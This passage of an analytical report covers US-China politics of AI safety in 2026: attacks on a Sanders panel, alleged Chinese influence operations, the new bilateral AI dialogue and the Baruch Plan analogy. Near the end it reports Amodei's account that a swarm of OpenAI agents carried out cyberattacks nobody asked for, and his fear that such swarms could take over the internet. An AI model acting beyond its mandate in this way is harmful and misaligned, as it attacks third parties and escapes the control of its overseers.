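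Leamer had a point about the institutions. Tsinghua is a state university under party leadership, and Fox News correctly reported that Xue chairs an AI governance committee backed by China's science ministry. But these affiliations don't show that either man was speaking on instructions, or that what he said was wrong. A Chinese scientist with no official role would be a safer guest for an American senator, but could say much less about what Beijing might accept.

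Other critics made narrower objections and did not accuse Sanders of working for China. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but opposed discussing them with an adversary. Representative Pat Harrigan pointed out that China had just blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. He asked why China should help decide how Americans handle a technology it was closing to them. One possible reply to both men is that an agreement with an adversary requires its consent.

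Robert Wright, who writes NonZero, replied that Leamer was smearing Sanders. He argued that calling critics unpatriotic helps the AI industry by discouraging both international agreements and rules at home. He likened this to McCarthyism, the hunt for alleged Communists in the 1950s, though he added that Leamer had not tried to get anyone fired. Tegmark had told Wright on a podcast that American companies found it easiest to avoid regulation by saying "But China!"

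Part of Wright's reply also relies on guilt by association. Leamer's backers have an obvious interest in building data centres, and readers should know about it, but it does not make his argument false. The same is true of Xue's position in the Chinese state.

### Claims about data centres

On 18 May the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes Bitcoin, made a much larger accusation. *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) called the Sanders panel the "culmination" of a foreign influence campaign against American data centres. Domino Theory reported that Sam Lyman, who wrote the paper, had been Bessent's adviser and chief speechwriter. Lyman described three routes of influence.

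| Alleged route | Evidence given | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Russian state media | Openly published articles and videos against American data centres | That they changed many Americans' minds |
| Groups funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai | Content close to Chinese government positions, and cooperation with state media | That Beijing directed their work on data centres |
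| European donors | Swiss and British money for groups that oppose data centres | That the money served Chinese aims |

The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN blamed data centres for rising American energy prices in October 2025, and *China Daily* made much the same claim in March 2026. Lyman observed that China was subsidising its own data centres at the time. This is good evidence that Beijing would like Americans to dislike data centres, but it does not explain why so many do.

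The evidence on Singham's groups is also worth taking seriously. A 2023 *New York Times* investigation described them as part of a global network of Chinese propaganda. Several congressional committees have since looked into them, but by Lyman's own account nobody had charged any of them with failing to register as a foreign agent. The evidence on the European donors hardly supports a case about China. The closest link Lyman offers is that one of their foundations paid for work to make China's Belt and Road construction projects abroad less polluting.

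Lyman also noted that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill 107 days after more than 230 organisations signed a letter demanding a moratorium. He took this speed as a sign of coordination. The groups did coordinate, since they signed the same letter, but campaigners write to Congress to get bills introduced, and the interval is not evidence that a foreign government was involved.

His case against Xue contains errors. He wrote that Xue gave a CGTN interview "less than three months" before the Sanders panel, but the interview was in February 2025, more than fourteen months before the panel. He also wrote that Xue used the panel to repeat China's objections to American chip controls, but Xue's remarks in the Pekingnology transcript do not mention them.

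Lyman's own figures suggest local concerns as a more ordinary explanation for the opposition. At least 54 American towns and counties had passed moratoriums. In Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, support for new ones fell from 69 per cent in 2023 to 35 per cent in April 2026. People who live near data centres can form opinions about noise, water and electricity bills without CGTN's influence, and Lyman acknowledged that Americans had legitimate concerns about water, energy and the grid.

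In *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026), experts called it far-fetched to think China was meaningfully driving opposition to US data centers. Samm Sacks, who studies US-China technology relations, thought the argument already existed in America and Chinese state media were "riding that wave." Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that it was bad politics to tell hundreds of millions of Americans that the Chinese Communist Party had paid for their opinions.

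### The covert accounts

On 10 June, three weeks after Lyman's report came out, the accusers got some evidence of secret activity. OpenAI announced in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China.

The first group posed as Americans on the social network X and wrote that data centres were raising household electricity bills. OpenAI thought the operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. They had asked ChatGPT for comic strips about the auctions that help set electricity prices, based on a real regional newspaper's reporting, and posted them with links to real news stories. An American who agreed with one of these posts would have been unlikely to know where it came from.

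The second group produced cartoons and comments attacking American tariffs and technology policy. Its operators asked for pictures of Trump only, with no sign of Xi or China. OpenAI also linked the group to accounts on X that falsely claimed that somebody had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

Most of the posts got little or no response. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far such operations spread, because it stayed on one platform and did not reach beyond its own accounts. OpenAI's finding of almost no effect is more convincing because its commercial interest in data centres might have tempted it to exaggerate the threat. But it could trace only operators who used ChatGPT, so it would miss any similar posts written with Chinese models.

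OpenAI did not connect the accounts to Sanders, his panel or any safety organisation, and the posts it described were about electricity prices and trade, not losing control of AI. Yet critics of Sanders soon used OpenAI's findings against him. In July, Rosen (2026) called China an "extraordinarily influential force" in the debate in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*. He wrote that what Americans now knew about China's covert efforts made Sanders's conduct "even more reprehensible", and accused progressive lawmakers of giving China "unwitting assistance". Near the end of the article, he conceded that the operation seemed to have had little effect.

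Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, kept closer to the evidence. In The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America’s tech debates*, he accused the party of exploiting American openness to divide people over data centres, both in state media and by "more disguised methods". He described what they were trying to do without claiming that they had succeeded.

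With both the covert accounts and the freeze movement, somebody in the rival country did try to exploit an American cause, so advocates could not honestly dismiss the whole charge as invented. They had to explain that trying to exploit a cause is different from succeeding, which takes longer than making the accusation.

### What happened to Sanders

In late July, Reuters reported that the American and Chinese governments were planning talks on AI for September, with Bessent expected to lead the American side. According to Webull's *Bernie Sanders Says Critics Were Wrong After Report Reveals US-China AI Talks*, Sanders wrote that people had told him three months earlier how wrong he was to talk to Chinese scientists, and that the two governments were now doing "exactly what should have happened all along".

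He was right about the critics who had treated any conversation with China about AI as surrender, since they would now have to accuse the Trump administration of surrender too. The planned talks were a weaker answer to people like Sobolik and Harrigan, because a government can negotiate with a rival while objecting to a senator who gives the rival's advisers a public platform. The talks also did not show that the United States should stop building data centres. There is no evidence that the panel led to the talks. Reuters traced them to Trump's meeting with Xi in May, which was already planned when Sanders held his event.

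Sanders did not retreat. On 3 September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, becoming the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Later that month he urged Trump to negotiate an AI treaty with Xi. He called Trump a "great deal maker" and cited Reagan's agreement with Gorbachev, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026). Unlike the data centre moratorium, a treaty would bind China too, so opponents would find it harder to call it a gift to Beijing.

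Sanders also found allies who were hard to portray as friends of China. At an event on AI in September, he shared a platform with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, whose podcast sometimes plays a song called "Take Down the CCP". This led to a different charge of guilt by association, from the left. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) accused Sanders and trade union leaders of joining hands with "the fascist right".

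Sanders could withstand the criticism better than most politicians. He won re-election in 2024, his seat is safe, and his opponents had been calling him a communist for decades. A first-term senator from a closely divided state might see the same headlines and decide not to invite Xue. Wright worried more about people of Chinese ancestry in the American technology industry, who might keep quiet about AI safety for fear that colleagues would question their loyalty. A count of bills or public events would not capture either effect.

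## What Americans make of Chinese statements on AI

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says American fears of losing such a race began with that plan. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites the same plan as early evidence that China is willing to cooperate on governing AI. MIRI, a Californian group, wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, so it had a reason to look for such evidence.

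### Warnings and ambitions

MIRI's memo collects nearly a decade of encouraging Chinese statements. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". That November, at Bletchley Park in England, China, the United States and other countries signed a declaration that many AI risks call for international cooperation. A year later Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that "reckless competition among countries" could produce a "gray rhino", a serious and obvious threat that people ignore.

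Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", and for measures to "forestall loss of control", when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026.

A hawk could also quote the same speech by Xi, published as *Full text* (2026). Xi called AI a historic opportunity that countries should seize, valued China's core "smart economy" industries at 1 trillion yuan or more, and compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and celebrated the founding of a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Much of this would trouble an American who worries about Chinese influence abroad.

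Specialists who studied the speech were unsure how much Xi's warning meant. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of comments gathered by a Stanford University project, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that this was his first known mention of losing control of AI in particular. In January, he had raised the subject at a study session of the Politburo, a top Party body, but only for future technologies in general. Arcesati also warned that Chinese officials use "control" in several senses, including political control and reliance on domestic technology. An essay published in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech used a broad definition that included preserving human judgment and power. American safety advocates usually use the word more narrowly, to mean preventing AI systems from acting against their makers' intentions.

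Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thought the change in emphasis was real. Chinese leaders used to mention safety briefly near the end of a speech, if at all, but Xi had now given it a prominent place. Lu thought this was because Chinese models were catching up with American ones, which made catastrophic risks seem less remote to Beijing. But Lu left open whether the shift was opportunistic, and noted that China still places only modest requirements on its most general models.

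Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thought that American policymakers were bound to dismiss much of Xi's speech, and that he was mainly addressing developing countries that have no leading AI companies of their own.

### Choosing what to quote

MIRI's memo and the American press took different sentences from Xi's speech. MIRI quoted his call for laws and warning systems, ending at the words "always under human control". In the next sentence, Xi said that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept", his usual complaint about measures such as American chip controls. Fortune (2026) put that complaint in its opening sentence. Xi was presumably worried about both AI and American restrictions, but a reader of the memo would see only the first worry, and a reader who saw only the top of the news story would see only the second.

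Neither choice was dishonest. MIRI announced that it was compiling evidence of a Chinese wish to coordinate, and reporters generally lead with conflict. But a quotation that somebody searched for is much weaker evidence than it looks.

Suppose a sincere government would include a quotable warning about AI in 40% of its speeches, and an insincere government would include one in 10%. A sceptic who thinks there is a 20% chance that China is sincere picks one speech at random and finds a warning. A sincere government is four times as likely to have included one, so the sceptic's estimate should rise to 50%.

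Suppose a campaigner reads twenty speeches and shows the sceptic the strongest warning. If the speeches are independent, even the insincere government would have an 88 per cent chance of giving at least one warning, and the sincere one would almost certainly give one, so the sceptic's estimate should rise only to about 0.22. The same arithmetic applies to a hawk who searches twenty speeches for a boast.

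Arcesati and Lu's approach is more informative because they compared the speech with what Xi had said before. An insincere leader could also start talking about loss of control, but an analyst who looks for changes won't find one in every speech. Americans could learn even more from China's actions. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected the speech to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can publish, and Americans could check whether either happens.

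### Arguing from China without quoting it

Many Americans who bring up China in debates about AI do not quote anyone Chinese. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing the bill, with a warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's plans for AI, and used it to support requests on subjects ranging from data centres to copyright.

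These examples come from an article in Transformer, a publication about AI. The article draws on a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and three co-authors, one of whom wrote the article. They argue that American companies, investors and officials were mainly responsible for building the race narrative. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls its most extreme form, a race to a decisive and lasting advantage, a "dangerous fiction".

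Part of their case is about what China is doing. The AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national AI strategy, is about using AI in ordinary industries. It does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, rather than to a weapon that only one country can have. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious national attempt at AGI would probably require. Chinese companies also have far less money than American ones. Zhipu AI, one of the better known, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

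The rest of the case is about who gained from the story. Scale AI had already won a $249 million Pentagon contract when its chief executive paid for a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Samm Sacks, the researcher who doubted that China was driving opposition to American data centres, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

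Americans have used the AI race with China to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips because it feared losing the race. Nvidia, which makes the chips, has argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. The same facts about China can't support both policies, so at least one side either misjudged what the race required or used it to defend a policy it wanted for other reasons.

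Some safety advocates helped spread the narrative. Jason Matheny had studied threats to human survival at Oxford before he helped shape the Biden chip controls. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in 2024 that democracies should develop AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from their rivals. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, funded two of the research centres that influenced the policy. It has since changed its name and is now Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. These advocates sincerely feared both AI and Chinese power, but they may have made their later work harder, because lobbyists could quote their warnings about China when arguing against safety rules.

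### Real grounds for concern

The lobbying does not show that the concern about China is mistaken. Air Force generals stood to gain from warning of a missile gap that did not exist, but a company can also profit from a real threat. The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors relies on Chinese plans and products rather than American claims.

China has set itself the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In its five-year plan of March 2026, it promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer fairly reads this as cautious, but it goes further than the AI+ Initiative did. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. During the Shanghai conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model strong enough to alarm policymakers in Washington.

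If Chinese companies can match American models on much smaller budgets, their low spending is also weak evidence that the United States will stay ahead. In a memo in the spring, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). If that is true, some American spending also pays for Chinese progress. And a government can seriously harm a rival with AI well short of AGI, for instance through cyberattacks.

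These points show that the two countries are competing, but not that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate the other for good, or that a particular safety rule would determine who gets there first. The opponents of SB 1047 needed to show how much time safety testing would take and why China could use that time to overtake the United States. Americans who regard China as a formidable rival can still ask for that evidence.

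Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously but still advise against racing. They argue that at most one country could win, and it might not be the United States. A race could also make war more likely and lead both countries to lose control of what they build. They conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and that the United States should avoid provoking it. By writing "yet", they concede something to the hawks, since a judgement about Chinese intentions in October 2026 could be out of date within a year.

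Lu's explanation of Xi's speech poses another problem for American advocates. If Chinese leaders take loss of control more seriously because their models are nearly as good as America's, then the progress that makes their warnings more believable also makes them more frightening competitors. An American who finds Xi more sincere than in 2023 may also think the United States has less of a lead to give up.

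### From Beijing to Washington

The week after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked the Sanders panel, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the agreement on 19 May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that the two governments had not held an official dialogue on AI since May 2024.

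On 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. He made the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. This separation probably helped, because Chinese officials could discuss accidents without appearing to accept the controls, and Bessent could tell American hawks that he had not offered to relax them.

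China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the first AI dialogue had taken place within that round of trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions, which makes it easier to link AI to trade issues, but they are less likely to know how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

Xi's visit ended on 25 September. The two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue in the autumn and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from getting worse. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained how serious an incident had to be or what each government would tell the other.

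### One dialogue with two names

The two governments used different names for the dialogue they had agreed on. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council confirmed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are otherwise almost identical. The White House also said that the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin on the agreement, used only "artificial intelligence", as did later reports of what Chinese leaders said.

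The difference could easily mislead an American. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, by which he and most researchers mean AI far more capable than people. Trump uses the term for all AI, including a chatbot that writes emails. A campaigner who told a senator that China had agreed to discuss superintelligence would be quoting the White House accurately but would probably give the senator the wrong idea. Chinese readers saw the ordinary term for AI, so they had no reason to think their government had taken up superintelligence.

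Each government could also present the result as its own. Trump got his term into an official American document on relations with China. Xi could tell Chinese readers that the United States had joined a dialogue on AI, after Beijing had asked for cooperation on the subject for years. Leaders who must satisfy both a foreign government and an audience at home often leave room for different accounts of an agreement, and here that did little harm because the agreement required so little. If the governments ever agree on a limit, they will also need to agree on what its wording means.

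On 23 October Foreign Minister Wang Yi told two American visitors that China and the United States should govern AI together and keep it under human control. He also proposed that the two countries discuss global rules and standards, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The visitors were John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's trustees, and the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, both of whom could pass the message to influential people in the United States.

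### "No illusions"

Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". They had also agreed to set up the direct channel for serious incidents. But he added that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, because the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

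The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he justified the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. This argument works even for listeners who believe nothing Xi says. Exchanging testing methods might be one answer to Senator Banks's question about what to raise with a China that cheats, because Americans are safer from Chinese accidents if the Chinese learn to test their models better, whatever Beijing's motives.

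The incident channel needs more trust than Bessent implied, though only when somebody uses it. If China reported that one of its models had escaped control and was attacking American computers, the embarrassment of admitting it would be a reason to believe the report. But a government that had launched the attack on purpose might send the same message to avoid blame. American officials would have to decide within hours whether to believe it, and it would help if they already knew their Chinese counterparts and had agreed with them what evidence should accompany a warning.

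Bessent could make this case more safely than Sanders could, because few people would accuse him of repeating Beijing's talking points after his attack on the Sanders panel. But he proposed much less than Sanders did, since sharing test methods does not stop either country from building anything.

### Shenzhen and after

Journalists covering Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November could emphasise the leaders' differences or their agreement on AI. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted Trump's attack on regulation with Xi's appeal for human control. Bessent emphasised the agreement, telling CNBC the day after the meeting that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that used AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself.

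Trump and Xi's agreement on military AI covers more than the understanding Xi reached with Biden in 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because "involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target or approves a list of hundreds in a few minutes. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

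Bessent still treated China as a rival in the same interview. He said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also defended that week's tighter chip rules.

By early December the dialogue had produced a first exchange during the September trade talks, an agreement to create an incident channel, a plan to compare testing methods and a spoken understanding on military AI. As far as outsiders could tell, the channel was still mostly an idea. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December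 at the G20 summit in Miami.

American advocates can fairly cite this as proof that both China and a Republican administration will talk about AI risks. It does not prove that China will accept a limit, because neither government seems to have asked the other for one.

### Did Chinese statements change Trump's tone?

On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Xi then visited Washington. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Xi may have persuaded him, but the timing alone does not show it.

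The change was smaller than the two quotations make it seem. They are about different questions, and a person can dismiss the idea of human extinction and still accept rules against AI-assisted fraud. Even in September, Trump's view, as *The New York Times* summarised it, was that a smart president was all anyone needed to rein in AI, which implies that he thought it might need reining in. His administration was already preparing for talks with China about AI risks when he made the "hoax" remark, and Bessent proposed the alert system six days later. So Trump's milder tone cannot have caused the policy of talking to Beijing.

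Xi's public statements are a weak explanation for Trump's softer attitude to guardrails. Xi's Shanghai speech about loss of control did not stop Trump from speaking of a hoax two months later. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that Xi said again during the September visit that AI must develop under human control. But at about that time Trump was still saying he was reluctant to add guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November he softened his attitude to guardrails but was still concerned about China. If Xi had convinced him that China would also hold back, we might expect Trump to have mentioned it.

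Xi's private remarks could have mattered more. He and Trump spent much of three days together, and no independent record of their conversations is public. The agreement itself could also have influenced Trump, because it was awkward for him to keep calling the risks of AI imaginary after announcing a dialogue on them. In that case, China would have contributed by being willing to sign something, much as Xi's joint announcement with Obama may have encouraged Obama to set a climate target.

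Warnings from American AI companies are at least as plausible a cause. Prominent people in technology and politics had been calling for stricter rules for weeks before the summit, and Amodei published his appeal for a slowdown in September. Trump at first rejected such warnings, but executives who build the technology are harder to dismiss as ignorant of it, and they can keep making their case in Washington after a foreign visitor leaves. Their warnings also gave Trump a reason to worry that did not depend on trusting Xi.

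AI incidents could have influenced Trump in the same way. Xiao wrote in early September that incidents involving the most advanced systems were increasing, and by the end of the month CBS News had reported on six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour involving OpenAI. But incidents had also been accumulating before the "hoax" remark, so they explain the timing only if Trump learned of a particular one in October.

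The midterm elections on 3 November are also a good explanation for why the president's words changed while his policy changed little. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans tend to prefer AI policies that put safety first, so he had a reason to sound less dismissive before his party faced the voters. After the vote, which a headline in The Straits Times called a "midterm humbling", he had a reason to look for more popular positions.

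These causes may well have worked together. An incident can make an executive's warning more convincing, and an executive's warning can make Xi's seem less like a trick. A researcher would need the following kinds of evidence to separate the causes.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Chinese statements | Notes of a meeting where Trump or his aides brought up Xi's words, followed by a change in what they proposed |
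| Company leaders' warnings | A call or meeting with them shortly before Trump's tone changed, and traces of their proposals in his remarks |
| AI incidents | A briefing on a particular incident, and milder remarks within days of it |
| The elections | Party polling on AI, milder remarks in closely contested states, and a return to the old tone afterwards |

If Trump became more cautious about AI, the issues he focused on could also help show whether Xi had influenced him. Xi talked about human control, while American voters also worry about jobs, children and electricity bills. Xi's influence would look more likely if Trump became more cautious only about military AI and loss of control, and less likely if he became more cautious about chatbots for teenagers.

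In his Shenzhen speech, sixteen days after the elections, he went back to attacking regulation, which slightly supports the electoral explanation. But he was speaking to foreign leaders, some of whom might want to regulate American companies, so he would have had a reason to attack it regardless of the elections. A better test would be what he says to Americans in 2027, after the midterms, when the dialogue with China is still supposed to be running.

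## How American safety proposals are heard in China

If an American proposes that both countries slow AI development while American models are better, a Chinese official may conclude that the real aim is containment, meaning holding back a rival's capabilities. A Chinese adviser who supports the proposal then risks being accused of helping the United States stay ahead.

This worry is different from the fear that the Americans will cheat. In the earlier example, Bloc C would accept a limit only if it put the chance of reciprocation above 0.6. If the limit would also fix its country in second place, the bloc's gain might fall from 4 to 2, which would raise the threshold to 0.75. If the gain fell to nothing, the bloc would refuse even if it were certain that the Americans would keep their word, though better terms might win it over.

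### The Baruch Plan

The United States made an offer of this kind in 1946, when it had about nine atomic bombs and no other country had any. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Harry Truman, presented a plan for the international control of atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. His plan built on a report by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, the head of a federal electricity agency. They had proposed that an international authority own or manage the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs.

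Baruch kept the authority and set tougher terms:

- On inspection, the authority's staff could enter any country to look for secret atomic work.
- On sanctions, a country that broke the rules would face "condign punishment", and the great powers could not use their UN vetoes to escape it.
- On the order of steps, control would arrive in stages, beginning with a survey of the world's uranium. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working.

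Soviet leaders could see that this order would require them to show foreigners their mines and factories while the Americans still had the bombs. A UN in which the United States had far more allies would judge whether the Soviets had cheated. Even after dismantling their last bomb, the Americans would know from experience how to build another.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the checks. This suited Moscow just as well, since the Americans would give up their weapons before anyone could look for Soviet ones.

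American actions did not help. On 1 July the American military exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll, and a commentator in *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, wrote that the test had undermined belief in American talk of disarmament. In late December the UN commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because it lacked Soviet consent.

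Different wording might have changed the result. Acheson thought the clause on punishment and vetoes was a mistake. A great power that broke the treaty would risk war however the UN voted, so the clause did little except give Moscow an easy reason to refuse. An American promise to stop making bombs when the treaty took effect would have addressed a more serious objection.

Stalin would probably have refused anyway. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the first Soviet reactor started up days before the UN vote. Four days after Baruch's speech, Maxim Litvinov, a deputy foreign minister who favoured cooperation with the West, privately told an American reporter that the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept inspection, and that if the West gave in to Soviet demands, it would soon face new ones. Litvinov put himself in danger by saying this, so it is better evidence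 than anything Gromyko said in public.

China later made the same complaint as the Soviet Union. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to the test ban of 1963, Beijing called it a "big fraud" meant to protect their nuclear monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the next year. In 1992 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries, including China, keep nuclear weapons and bars all other members from having them. China accepted an unequal rule once the rule favoured it. If its leaders think about AI in the same way, they will be more willing to discuss a limit once Chinese models have caught up with American ones. American chip controls are meant to keep them from catching up.

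### What Chinese advocates have won

Chinese safety advocates had made gains before September 2026, though few of these involved slowing AI development. Besides Tsinghua's academics and the association of safety institutes, the advocates include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that publishes the *State of AI Safety in China* reports. In July 2025 the two organisations issued a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that no model should cross, covering dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. An academy under the industry ministry helped organise the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024.

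The government's own measures are more mixed.

| Measure | Date | Binding | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim rules on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Yes | Political content, discrimination, privacy |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, revised September 2025 | No | Many risks, including weapons and loss of control |
| Labels on AI-generated content | In force September 2025 | Yes | Deception |
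| Amendment to the Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | Yes, in general terms | Support for AI research, with more monitoring of risks |

Safety advocates have got catastrophic risks into official guidance, but the detailed binding rules deal mostly with content. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a general AI law, but the 2025 plan did not. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That outlook helps advisers who want tests and emergency plans, but gives little support to those who want to stop AI development.

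Resistance comes mainly from people who put growth first. In 2023 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security firm 360, argued that failing to develop AI would be the greatest insecurity. The argument works well in Chinese because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). But he also wanted rules that make AI systems trustworthy. Tsinghua, where several leading safety advocates work, co-hosted the forum.

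Chinese safety advocates use American conduct both as an example to follow and as a grievance. Andrew Yao used the British and American safety institutes as a model when he called for a Chinese one. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Fu Ying said that worsening relations between China and the United States were hurting efforts to manage AI's risks. An adviser who blames Washington this way can keep arguing for safety, and may find it easier to do so.

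### Amodei's essay

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the leading AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Four days later the company's head, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

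Amodei proposed three steps, not necessarily in this order. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to allow this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

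Amodei argued that China limited how far the second step could go, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake American companies if they slowed down by more than their lead. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) quotes this passage and objects that it assumes, without evidence, that Chinese developers don't care about losing control of AI. Amodei also wrote that even if those projects avoided an accident, China could use their AI to dominate democracies militarily.

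He therefore asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wanted action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model.

In this argument, the American lead gives companies time for extra safety work. If American companies are nine months ahead, they can spend up to nine months on that work before a Chinese company catches up. If chip controls delay the Chinese by another nine months, the Americans have up to eighteen. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, so he saw the controls as part of the safety plan.

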